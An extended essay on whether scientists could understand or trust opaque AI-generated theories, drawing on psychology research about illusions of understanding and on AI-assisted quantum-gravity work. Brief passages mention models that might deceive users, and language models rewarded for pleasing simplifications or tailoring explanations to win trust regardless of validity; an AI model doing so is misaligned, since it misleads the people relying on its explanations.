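A teacher has to simplify, and a simplified lesson can be convincing but wrong. Suppose an AI explained the queen sacrifice by saying that White gives up material to develop the other pieces faster. This explanation is partly true, fits the example, and would seem plausible to a good player. But it leaves out the pawn, so anyone who applied the lesson when the pawn had not moved would lose.

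A lesson, like any post-hoc explanation, can misdescribe the system it is about. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may miss important behaviour, especially if a model is trying to deceive its user, and they consider direct inspection better when the stakes are high. They also suggest combining the two by altering a model's internal workings while it explains itself and checking whether its explanations match what happens. A model can also mislead without trying to deceive. If its developers reward it for explanations that people like, the short version without the pawn may be rewarded more than the correct one.

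Tests on new cases offer some protection if they include cases where the simplified lesson and the real idea give different answers. Someone who knows the idea only through the lesson may not be able to think of such cases. The tests also have to compare the pupils' answers with the facts, not just with the machine's answers. Vafa's transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly while implying absurd laws of gravity. A skilled teacher could have trained physicists to reproduce its answers about forces, and they would have learned its mistakes.

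Simple lessons are fine if, like the ideal gas law, they come with a warning about when they fail. For the lesson on the queen sacrifice, one sentence about the pawn would be enough.

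## Whether the feeling of understanding can be trusted

A plausible explanation can make people think they understand something when they don't. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) gives the example of the idea that we could get rid of nuclear waste by launching it into space, because the Sun is huge and would pull it in. This wouldn't work, because a rocket that leaves the Earth still moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, as the Earth does, and it would have to lose most of that speed to fall in. It would have to gain only about 12 kilometres per second to leave the solar system altogether.

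The sense of understanding is the satisfaction that comes with an explanation, whether or not the explanation is right. If it is only a feeling, then whether a physicist finds an opaque theory satisfying is not evidence for or against the theory.

### Trout's case against the feeling

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), the philosopher J. D. Trout argues that scientists and laypeople wrongly treat the feeling of understanding as a sign that an explanation is correct. He points out that people have felt sure of many false explanations, such as that demons cause mental illness. Ptolemy was so sure that the Earth was at the centre of the universe that he thought it "idle to seek for causes" of why things fall towards it. Copernicus, who put the Sun there instead, wrote that "the mind shudders" at the alternatives. Both men were certain, so we can't tell from their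 certainty which of them was right.

Trout thinks that two well-known biases produce much of the feeling, one of which is hindsight. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as Nixon meeting Mao. Afterwards they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People overestimated the odds they had given to events they thought had happened, and underestimated the odds they had given to events they thought had not. Three to six months after the trip, 84% of them showed this bias. Similarly, a physicist who hears that a machine's theory has correctly predicted a new particle might feel that the particle was to be expected all along.

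The other bias is overconfidence. Fischhoff and two colleagues asked people which causes of death were most frequent in the United States, and at what odds they would bet on their answers:

| Odds people gave of being right | Correct answers if the odds were accurate | Actual correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
| 10,000 to 1 or more | At least 99.99% | 85–90% |

Experts do this too. Trout cites evidence that physicists, economists and demographers are overconfident even about their own subjects.

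But people who were surer of their answers were also right more often, so their confidence, though exaggerated, was still some guide to accuracy. These figures concern facts about causes of death, and people might judge their grasp of an explanation more or less accurately than their knowledge of a fact.

Trout thinks an accurate explanation is better than a satisfying but inaccurate one, even if people cannot see how the parts of the accurate one work. He thinks the feeling of understanding more often leads us to accept false claims, but that it can also make us "squeamish about accepting true claims that we don't personally understand". This is a fair warning to anyone who would reject an opaque theory because it feels wrong. His argument does not support a theory that only predicts, because he is comparing explanations and such a theory may not contain one.

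### A skill, or a drive to find causes

In *Making sense of understanding*, de Regt (2004) accepts Trout's challenge and defends a kind of understanding that matters for knowledge. He considers a theory intelligible to scientists if they have the skill to use it, whether or not they feel they understand it. According to *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, both philosophers identify understanding with what people can do, but Trout considers it an objective property of a person, while de Regt thinks it depends on the context.

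One of Trout's examples shows that people can have a skill without the feeling of understanding. In memory experiments, people spent several days listening to words spoken in a few different voices, thinking they were only learning the words. They later recognized words faster and more accurately in the same voices, so they had also learned the voices without noticing. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves may have learned in a similar way, since they solved more puzzles without being able to name the idea behind them. People can also have the feeling without the skill, as does someone who wants to drop nuclear waste into the Sun.

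If de Regt is right, physicists who object to an opaque theory should base their objection on what they cannot do with it rather than on their unease. One real objection would be that they cannot tell which way a result will change when they change the experiment.

The feeling may still be useful. In her 1998 paper *Explanation as Orgasm*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik proposed that evolution made explanations enjoyable so that people would look for causes, just as it made sex enjoyable so that they would reproduce. A satisfying explanation can still be false, as sex can fail to produce a baby, but the drive is worth having if it leads people to real causes often enough.

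On this view, dissatisfaction with an opaque theory could keep scientists looking for the reasons behind it, but would not be evidence against it. Physicists were right to keep treating Balmer's formula as a puzzle, even though its predictions were correct. Trout considers satisfaction dangerous because it ends the search. A drive can also mislead us when conditions change, as our taste for sugar does in a supermarket. Shiffrin and colleagues warn that large language models tailor their explanations to win the questioner's trust, often regardless of whether the answers are valid.

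### Explaining how a zipper works

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people judge their own understanding in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure:

1. Participants learned to rate their understanding from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
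3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

When people rated how well they understood how things work, they first put themselves at about the middle of the scale, according to Cook's interview with the psychologist Steven Sloman, *You Do Not Think Alone*. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta, so it is not just general overconfidence.

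People may confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. They want to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. An engineer who used an opaque theory every day would know how to use it, and could easily come to feel that they understood it.

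The fall in ratings has other possible explanations. In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson mentions regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be closer to average the next time. But regression would raise low ratings as well as reduce high ones, so it should not lower the average unless the experimenters chose things that people had rated highly.

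*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) raises a harder problem. People who had tried to explain a zipper also lowered their ratings of how well they understood how snow forms. Even people who only copied out an explanation lowered their ratings, though by less. In Wilson's experiments, ratings fell further for devices that people had not explained than for those they had, and part of the effect lasted a week. Since thinking about a zipper doesn't reveal gaps in a person's knowledge of snow, explaining seems to make people stricter about what they count as understanding, as well as revealing particular gaps.

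Either way, their first ratings did not reliably show what they could explain. A physicist who feels they understand a machine's theory could try the same exercise by writing down, step by step, why one of its predictions should be true. If the explanation stops at "because the program predicts it", the physicist has been relying on familiarity with the output.

### Irrelevant brain scans

Deena Weisberg and colleagues, including Keil, studied how people judge someone else's explanations. One of their 18 examples was the "curse of knowledge": people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. A bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans had traced the effect to circuits in the frontal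 lobe. This added nothing to either explanation, because participants were not told how the circuits would produce the mistake.

The experimenters asked 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts to rate how satisfying they found the explanations, from −3 to 3. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The irrelevant neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students, but not to the experts, who found a good explanation less satisfying when it contained the neuroscience.

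*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, by Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), describes an online version with 430 people, of whom 84 had a doctorate or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings of the explanations mainly among people with less expertise. Experts rated bad explanations lower when they contained irrelevant neuroscience.

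Yet the experts were no better than other people at telling good explanations from bad ones. Participants overall were only slightly more satisfied with good explanations, which averaged 0.89 on a seven-point scale, than with bad ones, which averaged 0.20. In Weisberg's study, the averages were 0.88 and −0.28. Some experts gave two or three points to a statement that merely repeated the finding.

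The added neuroscience has a mild effect on laypeople, according to an analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants that Väth and colleagues cite. Pictures of brains do not seem to have a special effect, as *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* (2015) argues, and Weisberg's participants read only words. The length of the text does not explain the effect either. People seem to like explanations that refer to a more basic science, even when the reference adds nothing.

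People have other preferences that have little to do with accuracy. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018) lists preferences for explanations that are longer, cite more causes, or add an empty label, as when Molière's doctor says opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. *The Flatland Fallacy* argues that psychologists, by contrast, are drawn to explanations too simple for what they study, partly because simple explanations feel like understanding. A scientist who prefers simple explanations might reject a correct theory just because it has many interacting parts.

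These results suggest that technical vocabulary could make a circular account of an opaque theory feel satisfying. In the experiments, the added neuroscience did not mislead people who knew the field, but nobody would have such expertise in a machine's new concepts.

### Hearing that scientists understand

People can gain a sense of understanding without reading any explanation. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb invented natural phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock and a weather system that rains helium. They told some participants that scientists understood the phenomenon and others that they did not yet, and explained it to neither group. In all four experiments in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), people rated their own understanding higher when told that scientists understood the phenomenon.

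The difference was small but consistent, according to Brown University (2016), where Sloman works. The first experiment had 69 participants. Ratings of how well people understood the rock or the rain were low in both groups. In *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, Fullerton, Sloman and Chan tested whether the idea also holds in China, a more collectivist society, and report the result they predicted.

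Sloman and Rabb think people fail to separate what they know from what others around them know. This is often harmless, because someone who doesn't know how a transmission works can ask a mechanic. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) suggests that scientists may not be so different from laypeople, whose understanding is coarse and full of gaps. He thinks science works anyway because scientists learn to use what others understand.

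In one of Sloman and Rabb's experiments, participants did not rate their own understanding of a phenomenon any higher when told that scientists understood it but kept their explanation secret. An explanation that nobody can follow is as inaccessible as a secret one. So if people respond to machines as they do to scientists, hearing that a machine has a correct but opaque theory should not make them feel that they understand nature any better.

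Wilson notes that people also think they know more about a subject when they can easily look it up on the internet. A chatbot that offered to explain the theory at any time would make an explanation seem available, even if what it said was wrong or too simple. But Sloman and Rabb told their participants about human scientists, and people may trust a machine either less or more. Researchers could test this by telling one group that scientists understand the glowing rock, another that only an AI does, and a third that an AI does and will explain it on request.

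### Scientists and models that predict well

In a 2024 article in Nature, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett applied this research to AI in science. They argue that AI tools appeal to scientists because they seem to overcome human limits on time, attention and objectivity. Scientists who rely on them may then suffer from three illusions:

- They think they understand a phenomenon better than they do, because the tool predicts it well.
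- They think they are considering every possible hypothesis, when they are considering only those that the tool can test.
- They think the tool has no point of view, when it reflects its training data and the choices of its developers.

Messeri and Crockett fear that scientists could produce more while understanding less. AlphaFold might create an illusion of understanding, because a biologist who can get the shape of any protein in minutes could forget that nobody knows how the chain folds.

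Shiffrin and colleagues think that scientists have such illusions even without AI, and that precise models make them worse. They give an example from the 1690s, when the diarist Samuel Pepys asked Isaac Newton whether it was easier to throw at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. Newton correctly calculated that the first was the most likely. The chances are 66.5%, 61.9% and 59.7%.

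Newton also gave Pepys a reason in words. A player with six dice wins whenever he throws a six, but a player with twelve may throw a six and still lose, because he needs two. This sounds convincing, but the same argument would apply to coins, where the second player has the advantage. The chance of at least one head in six tosses is 98.4%, while the chance of at least two in twelve is 99.7%. Newton's explanation was wrong even though his answer was right, and his correct calculation did not reveal the mistake.

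Other scientists recognize the gaps in their understanding. Shiffrin and colleagues mention aircraft wing designers who admit that they cannot explain their mathematical models, even though the models work well. Some experts replied that the Navier–Stokes equations provide the explanation. Shiffrin and colleagues answer that having the equations is not the same as understanding turbulent air, and that manufacturers still test their designs in wind tunnels.

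Several psychologists have replied to Shiffrin and colleagues, and their arguments also bear on Messeri and Crockett's. Motz, Magliano and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Understanding Is For* that we should ask only whether understanding is adequate for its purpose, not whether it is complete. A biologist who wants to find a drug may understand a protein well enough without knowing how it folds. This is a good reply to the complaint that scientists' explanations are incomplete, since every explanation is. It is less effective against Messeri and Crockett's worry that scientists will misjudge how much they understand, because the biologist can safely rely on their understanding only if they know which purposes it is adequate for.

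In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) thinks scientists can protect themselves from these illusions by treating every explanation as provisional. They can also write down their predictions before seeing the data, which prevents hindsight bias, and state their theories as formal models. These methods expose a false theory when its predictions fail, but if an opaque theory's predictions all came true, they would not reveal that scientists only thought they understood it. To find out whether they did, scientists would have to write down their own predictions before consulting the machine, and see whether they were right.

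In *Understanding as Designed Projection*, Huang (2026) attributes part of the problem to measurement. An experiment records only part of what happens, and no analysis can recover what was not measured. A model may therefore predict well without revealing the mechanism.

*Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* agrees with Shiffrin and colleagues that some illusions are unavoidable, but argues that scientists can avoid others by thinking for themselves. Companies that sell language models promise to save scientists that effort. The experiments on explaining partly support this warning, because people became less sure of themselves when they had to write their own explanation. A scientist who asked a language model to write the explanation would miss much of that experience.

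### Dissatisfied, or satisfied too easily?

The experiments suggest that scientists could either stay dissatisfied with an opaque theory or be satisfied too easily, depending largely on what accompanies the theory.

If the machine supplied only numbers, scientists would probably be dissatisfied. Sloman and Rabb's participants had a description of the glowing rock but no explanation, and most did not think they understood it. The wing designers had excellent predictions and still said they could not explain their models. Shiffrin and colleagues observe that many physicists are pleased with quantum field theory, which predicts the behaviour of particles extremely well, while others still ask why its constants have the values they do. Those physicists can at least read the theory. An opaque theory would leave them with more questions and less material for answering them.

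If the machine also supplied a fluent explanation, scientists might well be satisfied too soon. Even a poor explanation can be satisfying, and experts in Väth's study were no better than others at recognizing one that only repeated the result. A long record of correct predictions would make the explanation more convincing, although the record would support only the predictions. Scientists would also have little reason to look for a better explanation once they had one they liked.

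Neither prediction is certain, because most participants were not scientists. They gave their ratings within minutes and had nothing to lose by being wrong, whereas a physicist may spend years on a theory and has rivals looking for flaws. But years of use can also produce satisfaction without any new explanation, as they did with Newton's gravity. Shiffrin and colleagues recall that John von Neumann told a struggling student that in mathematics "you don't understand things, you just get used to them".

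A scientist could test their feeling of understanding by trying to explain the theory to a sceptical colleague and to predict a new case without the machine. Satisfaction would be more credible if it remained afterwards, and dissatisfaction would be more credible if the scientist could point to the step where the attempt failed.

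## A theory of quantum gravity that only a machine could follow

Physicists use general relativity to describe gravity and quantum mechanics to describe everything else, and the two theories conflict. An electron can be in a superposition of two places. Since it has mass, it should bend space-time slightly around each place, so the shape of space-time should be in a superposition too. But quantum mechanics normally assumes a space-time with one definite shape. A theory of quantum gravity would resolve the conflict. When physicists imagine a machine finding an answer that people cannot follow, they often have this theory in mind.

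### Out of reach of experiment

Particle physicists usually start with an approximate answer and add smaller and smaller corrections. When two particles collide at energy E, the corrections from quantum gravity look roughly like this:

approximate answer × [1 + c₁(E/Eₚ)² + c₂(E/Eₚ)⁴ + …]

Eₚ is the Planck energy, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ gigaelectronvolts (GeV). When theorists try to calculate the numbers c₁, c₂ and so on from general relativity, they get infinite results, so they would have to measure the numbers. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, E is at most 13,600 GeV and (E/Eₚ)² is about 10⁻³⁰, so the corrections are far too small to matter. Near the Planck energy, the corrections are all equally important, and physicists would need infinitely many measurements before they could predict anything.

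A successful theory would have to give finite predictions at any energy, agree with general relativity about planets and stars, and explain the entropy of black holes. Entropy measures how many arrangements of a thing's microscopic parts would look the same from outside. In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking worked out that a black hole's entropy is a quarter of its surface area, in units of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁷⁰ square metres. But black holes have no microscopic parts in general relativity, so that theory can't explain their entropy.

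The corrections are also too small for physicists to measure. 果壳 reports that a collider would have to be about 10¹⁵ times as powerful as the Large Hadron Collider to show gravity's quantum effects directly. With the same magnets, the radius would have to grow in proportion, from the Large Hadron Collider's 4.3 kilometres to about 450 light-years. Physicists have proposed tabletop experiments to test whether gravity can entangle two small masses. These might show whether gravity is quantum at all, but they would not distinguish between most of the candidate theories.

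String theory is the leading candidate for a theory of quantum gravity. By a common estimate, it allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different universes, and nobody knows whether ours is one of them. Andreas Karch, who has worked on such theories for decades, thinks physicists have enough ideas but too few experiments.

### How far AI has come in theoretical physics

The test in which GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems covered only part of a theorist's work. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) describe most of the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist adapts a known technique to a new case. One problem was to work out when information starts to come back out of a certain kind of black hole. Raju and others had solved a five-dimensional version in an earlier paper. To solve the four-dimensional version, an AI system had to find that paper, change the equations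 and write a program to solve them. Two of the weaker systems used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

Chandra and colleagues ran each system once with access to the web and once without:

| System | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

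Many of the problems need detailed formulas from the literature, but the models' scores hardly changed without web access, so the models must have memorized much of that literature. Chandra and colleagues do not believe that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the problems.

The one problem that no system solved was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve. It is perhaps the problem most like finding a law of nature. The failure is weak evidence that AI cannot find laws, because this was a single problem and its wording was slightly tricky. But theorists also have to construct theories, choose good questions and turn those questions into calculations, and the test covered none of that. Chandra and colleagues find that current systems are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when they get stuck. When asked for new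 problems, the systems focus on details that people find dull.

*FrontierPhysics* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems carry out whole research projects. Each of its 56 tasks, which 42 physicists based on their own research, requires a system to review the literature, plan and do the work, and write a paper. No system passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27%. The systems failed mainly because they reasoned carelessly and lacked expert intuition, and less because of gaps in their knowledge of physics.

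AI has also contributed to research on gravity. Harvard (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer to a gluon problem that had stalled Andrew Strominger and three other physicists, and that another OpenAI model proved it in 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it by hand and writing the paper. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) announced a similar result for gravitons, the particles that would carry gravity in a quantum theory. It concludes that a class of interactions physicists had long assumed impossible can occur under certain conditions. In both cases people understood the question and could follow the answer.

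### A proposal worked out with GPT-6 Astra

A much more ambitious paper, *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026), appeared on 25 November 2026. It proposes a quantum theory of gravity in four dimensions, though only for space-time without matter. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran is a physicist at Stanford who also thanks his "OpenAI colleagues" in the paper. He developed several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

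His theory describes space-time in pieces called causal diamonds. Suppose a lamp flashes and a clock later strikes. The diamond contains every event that a signal from the flash could reach and from which a signal could still reach the clock before it strikes. Its boundary consists of light rays. The construction has three main steps:

1. General relativity restricts which shapes of space-time are possible. Chandrasekaran solves these restrictions on the boundary, which leaves two functions that can vary freely along each light ray, and some further data where the two halves of the boundary meet.
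2. He replaces these quantities with quantum ones.
3. He joins neighbouring diamonds by adding up the contributions of every quantum state their shared boundary could have.

Chandrasekaran says this gives finite answers where the usual series of corrections gives infinite ones. A simple integral shows how that can happen:

∫₁^∞ dx / [x(1 + Gx)] = ln[(1 + G)/G]

For G = 0.01 the answer is about 4.6. But if someone expands the integrand in powers of G before integrating, the first term is the integral of 1/x, which is infinite. The infinity comes from the order of the steps. Chandrasekaran reports a similar result for a pair of gravitons that appear and annihilate. He also derives the Bekenstein–Hawking entropy and recovers Einstein's equations, including the first quantum correction.

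Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London who works on a rival theory, replied the next day in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026). He argues that the paper does not come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. One of his objections applies to any attempt to turn a classical theory into a quantum one. The order in which we multiply a position x and a momentum p matters in quantum mechanics but not in classical physics. The classical theory therefore doesn't determine whether, for example, x²p² should become xppx or the average of xxpp and ppxx, which differ by ħ², where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π.

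Oppenheim suggests three checks for any proposed theory, and thinks Chandrasekaran's fails all of them:

- **Black-hole entropy.** The theory should give the right entropy by counting microscopic states. Chandrasekaran uses an older method that does not count them.
- **Symmetry.** The theory should not depend on how physicists label points in space-time. Chandrasekaran imposes this as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies it.
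- **The classical limit.** The theory should reduce to general relativity. Chandrasekaran's argument uses a quantum operator for energy that he never constructs.

Chandrasekaran would dispute at least the second, since he says in his introduction that an appendix shows his version of gravity satisfies the axioms. Oppenheim knows the subject well but admits that he has not checked everything. He had a group of Claude agents list 21 known obstacles and check the paper against them. They reported that it overcomes one, sidesteps seven, assumes six away and does not mention the other seven.

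atdotde's *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), a physicist's blog post, also relies on Claude to discuss the paper, because "nobody has the actual time to read papers anymore". The blogger concludes that important problems remain. Within two days, then, physicists had used one company's AI to examine a theory that another company's AI had helped to write.

Specialists can follow the theory, though, because Chandrasekaran wrote it in concepts they share. That allowed Oppenheim to find the missing operator. If GPT-6 Astra had produced only a program that calculated black-hole entropies, Oppenheim would have had no argument to examine. But even a readable theory can be opaque in practice if nobody has time to read it. 果壳 reports that the number of papers on high-energy theory rose by about 30% in the first ten months of 2026, after never growing by more than 8% a year in the previous two decades.

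### What "correct" could rest on

Daniel Harlow's point is that no program could certify a theory of quantum gravity, partly because a valid proof does not show that nature obeys the axioms, which is a matter for experiment. Physicists also do not agree on what the axioms of quantum gravity should be. When the Gross committee examined OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, by contrast, it could compare the theorem with axioms that mathematicians had discussed for decades.

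A proof checker could still help test such a theory. People can understand Oppenheim's three checks. If someone could also state them exactly, a program might prove that a machine's theory satisfies all three, even if nobody could follow the theory or the proof. Physicists would then know that the theory was consistent with general relativity and gave the right entropy, which would be a considerable achievement.

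But several theories might pass the same checks and still disagree near the Planck energy, just as an inverse-square law and a spring law can give a planet the same circular orbit. Astronomers can tell those two laws apart by observing another planet, such as Jupiter, but telling theories of quantum gravity apart may require a collider 450 light-years in radius. Physicists usually choose between such theories by asking which assumes less, or which explains something that the other takes for granted, and they cannot do this with a theory they cannot read.

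Physicists could also come to trust a theory because it explains numbers they have already measured. For example, a proton is about 1,836.15267 times as heavy as an electron, and nobody can calculate this ratio without measuring other quantities first. If a theory with no adjustable numbers gave the first ten digits correctly, few physicists would attribute the match to luck. Bohr's model earned trust this way when it gave the constant in Balmer's formula.

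Opacity weakens even this kind of evidence, because the machine would already have the answer in its data. If a computer tried ten billion unrelated formulas, on average about one would match ten digits by chance. With a readable theory, physicists can see how many choices its inventor made and whether each had some other justification. If the theory is opaque, they would need a complete record of the machine's search, or a correct prediction of a number that nobody had yet measured.

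Opacity does more harm in quantum gravity than in protein science. Biologists can test AlphaFold's structures and use them to look for drugs, but a theory of quantum gravity has no obvious use of this kind. 4gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026) pokes fun at people who expect AI to solve quantum gravity and then supply teleporters and antigravity machines. The theory would change almost no predictions at energies people can reach, so most of its value would lie in what it let people understand.

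### What physicists say they would accept

Kagan-Kans asked several physicists whether they would take the answer to quantum gravity if it meant the end of physics done by people. According to 果壳, Matthew Schwartz joked that this would be selling one's soul to the devil, then said he would do it and people would just have to be humbler. Harlow said he would find a bar and play the piano. Juan Maldacena would accept it if people could still understand the answer.

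Their objections differed. Harlow would be unhappy even with a clear, short theory if a machine had found it, because he wants people to make the discovery. Maldacena would be happy with that theory but not with one that nobody could follow. Only Schwartz seems willing to accept a theory that a machine found and nobody can follow. So a physicist who is reluctant to accept such a theory may not be objecting to its opacity.

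Mario Krenn calls a future in which people can only puzzle over machines' results a dystopia. Raju was more relaxed about where answers come from, and said physicists could only welcome being told what dark matter is. But it would matter what they were told. Experimenters could use and test the claim that dark matter consists of particles of a certain mass, whereas physicists might learn nothing about what dark matter is from a program that predicted the motion of galaxies.

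Some physicists ask only that a result survive testing. David Sutherland, who ranks reproducibility above interpretability, told Malone that he could imagine AI doing the whole research cycle while a person steered it and acted as a "sanity check". In *Can a Computer Devise a Theory of Everything?* (Overbye, 2020), the cosmologist Michael Turner said that theories could come from deep principles, religion or "the local drunk", provided physicists tested them thoroughly before relying on them.

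This standard is sensible for most of physics, but quantum gravity can hardly meet it. Other people could rerun a machine's calculation and get the same result, but that would only show the calculation was reproducible. Without experiments, a person acting as a sanity check would have to judge the theory by its content. Sutherland can put understanding second because he can usually count on tests, but physicists would have few tests for a theory of quantum gravity.

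In the same article, Lisa Randall of Harvard compared equations that nobody can interpret to measurements that nobody can yet explain. The comparison works for an equation that experiments have confirmed, such as Balmer's, but not for an untested one, which comes only from the computer and not from nature as a measurement does.

### Is it anthropocentric to want to understand?

Schwartz had defended his position four years before the interviews, arguing in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022) that the wish to understand AI's conclusions reflects an "anthropocentric bias". Astronomers taught people that they are not at the centre of the solar system, and geologists taught them that the Earth is far older than they had thought. In his view, people must now accept that their way of understanding isn't special either.

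Schwartz supports this by comparing the sizes and growth rates of brains and language models. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and a cat's has about 10 trillion. Google's language model PaLM had 540 billion parameters in 2022, and such models had been growing about tenfold a year. The brains of human ancestors took 10 million years to triple in size. Schwartz concludes that machines will overtake people, and that expecting them to explain their ideas to us is like expecting us to teach calculus to a cat.

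These sizes are a poor measure of understanding. By this count a cat is 18 times as large as PaLM, but a version of PaLM could answer many college-level science questions. Schwartz's conclusion does not depend on the count, though. Machines may well come to use concepts that people cannot learn.

Schwartz's best example comes from particle physics, where neural networks are better than traditional methods at recognizing top quarks from their decay products. Physicists can find simple quantities that explain much of a network's success, but the network always does a little better than those quantities alone, and he thinks the gap will grow. He adds that physicists value symmetries partly because they make laws easier for people to grasp, and that other concepts may suit machines better.

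But physicists trained these networks on collisions simulated using the known laws of particle physics. The networks sort collisions better than people can, but they rely on laws that people wrote down. The example shows that a complete account of a good classifier may be too complicated for anyone to use, but not that nature's basic laws are too complicated to use.

Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study doubts that the laws of nature are beyond human understanding. He told Overbye that over the centuries they have turned out to rest on "fewer, deeper, simpler if more abstract, mathematical ideas". He said Newton would have no trouble catching up if he came back, since ordinary students do it in four years. This is some reason for hope, but the laws found so far are necessarily ones that people were able to find, and the rest may be harder. Steven Weinberg suspected that if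 humans are not smart enough to understand the final theory, they are not smart enough to build a computer that can find it either. That seems wrong, because AlphaZero's programmers built a program that plays chess much better than they do.

The comparison with astronomy has another weakness. When people accepted that the Earth goes round the Sun, they gave up a flattering belief, but they understood the new theory at least as well as the old one. Schwartz asks them to give up understanding itself. People can admit that they are unimportant in the universe and still want to know how it works, and they are not being self-centred if a machine's understanding doesn't satisfy them.

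Schwartz has a good reply to one of Krenn's arguments. Krenn and his colleagues proposed in 2022 that a machine that understands something should be able to pass its understanding on to a person. Schwartz compares this to the saying that you do not understand an idea unless you can explain it to a child. He points out that a child has the same kind of brain as a Nobel laureate, but a machine's may be very different from a person's. A mathematician who cannot teach calculus to a cat can still understand calculus. Krenn's test is therefore too strict for judging whether a machine understands something, though it is still a good test of whether people have learned anything.

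### Understanding that belongs to a machine or a team

Freeborn's account allows that a machine could understand quantum gravity even if no person did. On this account, understanding requires an internal model of real patterns, which a machine can have. A pattern is real if a short description of it can replace a long list of data and make reliable predictions. Understanding comes in degrees, but a system that has only memorized its data has none.

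The results of TheoPhysEval fit badly with sceptics' description of language models as "stochastic parrots" that recombine phrases without grasping what they mean. The models had memorized many formulas, but the answers were unpublished, and GPT-6 Astra found mistakes in solutions by the experts who set the problems. Freeborn is cautious about language models, and thinks researchers should first ask whether such a model understands language, and only then whether this gives it any understanding of the world.

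Quantum gravity raises another problem for his account. He describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which neural networks learned random labels perfectly, although the same kind of network also does well on new examples when the labels are real. Because a network can fit its training data without finding a pattern, researchers have to test it on new cases. Physicists could test whether a machine had mastered the mathematics of its theory, but they have almost no new cases for testing its predictions about gravity near the Planck energy. So even on an account that does not require a human mind, they would have little evidence that the machine understood quantum gravity rather than a consistent theory of something else.

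Scientists might also understand something as a group that none of them understands alone. About 3,000 scientists sign the papers of ATLAS, one of the large experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, and no individual could explain every magnet, chip and line of code. Theoretical physics is divided up too, as Chandra and colleagues found when they collected their 50 problems. When we say physicists understand the results of ATLAS, we mean they understand them together. One could argue that a machine would simply be another member of the team.

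The team works because its members can question one another. Caterina Doglioni, who works on ATLAS, told Malone that large review committees "check basically everything that goes on". A physicist who does not understand the magnets can ask an engineer why the field is stable and use the answer to judge whether a measurement is reliable.

GPT-6 Astra has already played this role, since the experts could check the errors it found in their solutions. Strominger's group took a week to turn a machine's proof into something that four physicists understood. In these cases it makes sense to say that a team of people and machines understood the physics, because the machines' answers used concepts that the people already had.

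A machine that could not explain its theory to anyone would differ from the other members of a research team, because its colleagues could use its results but could not tell when its work had gone wrong or how it affected theirs. If the whole theory were opaque in this way, the people on the team would contribute nothing to understanding it. We might still say that "science" understood quantum gravity, but we would mean only that a machine did.

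Edward Witten, Arkani-Hamed's colleague, told Overbye in 2020 that he would be interested in talking with a machine if it seemed curious about physics. Kagan-Kans reports that by November 2026, Witten was crediting Claude Opus in his papers.
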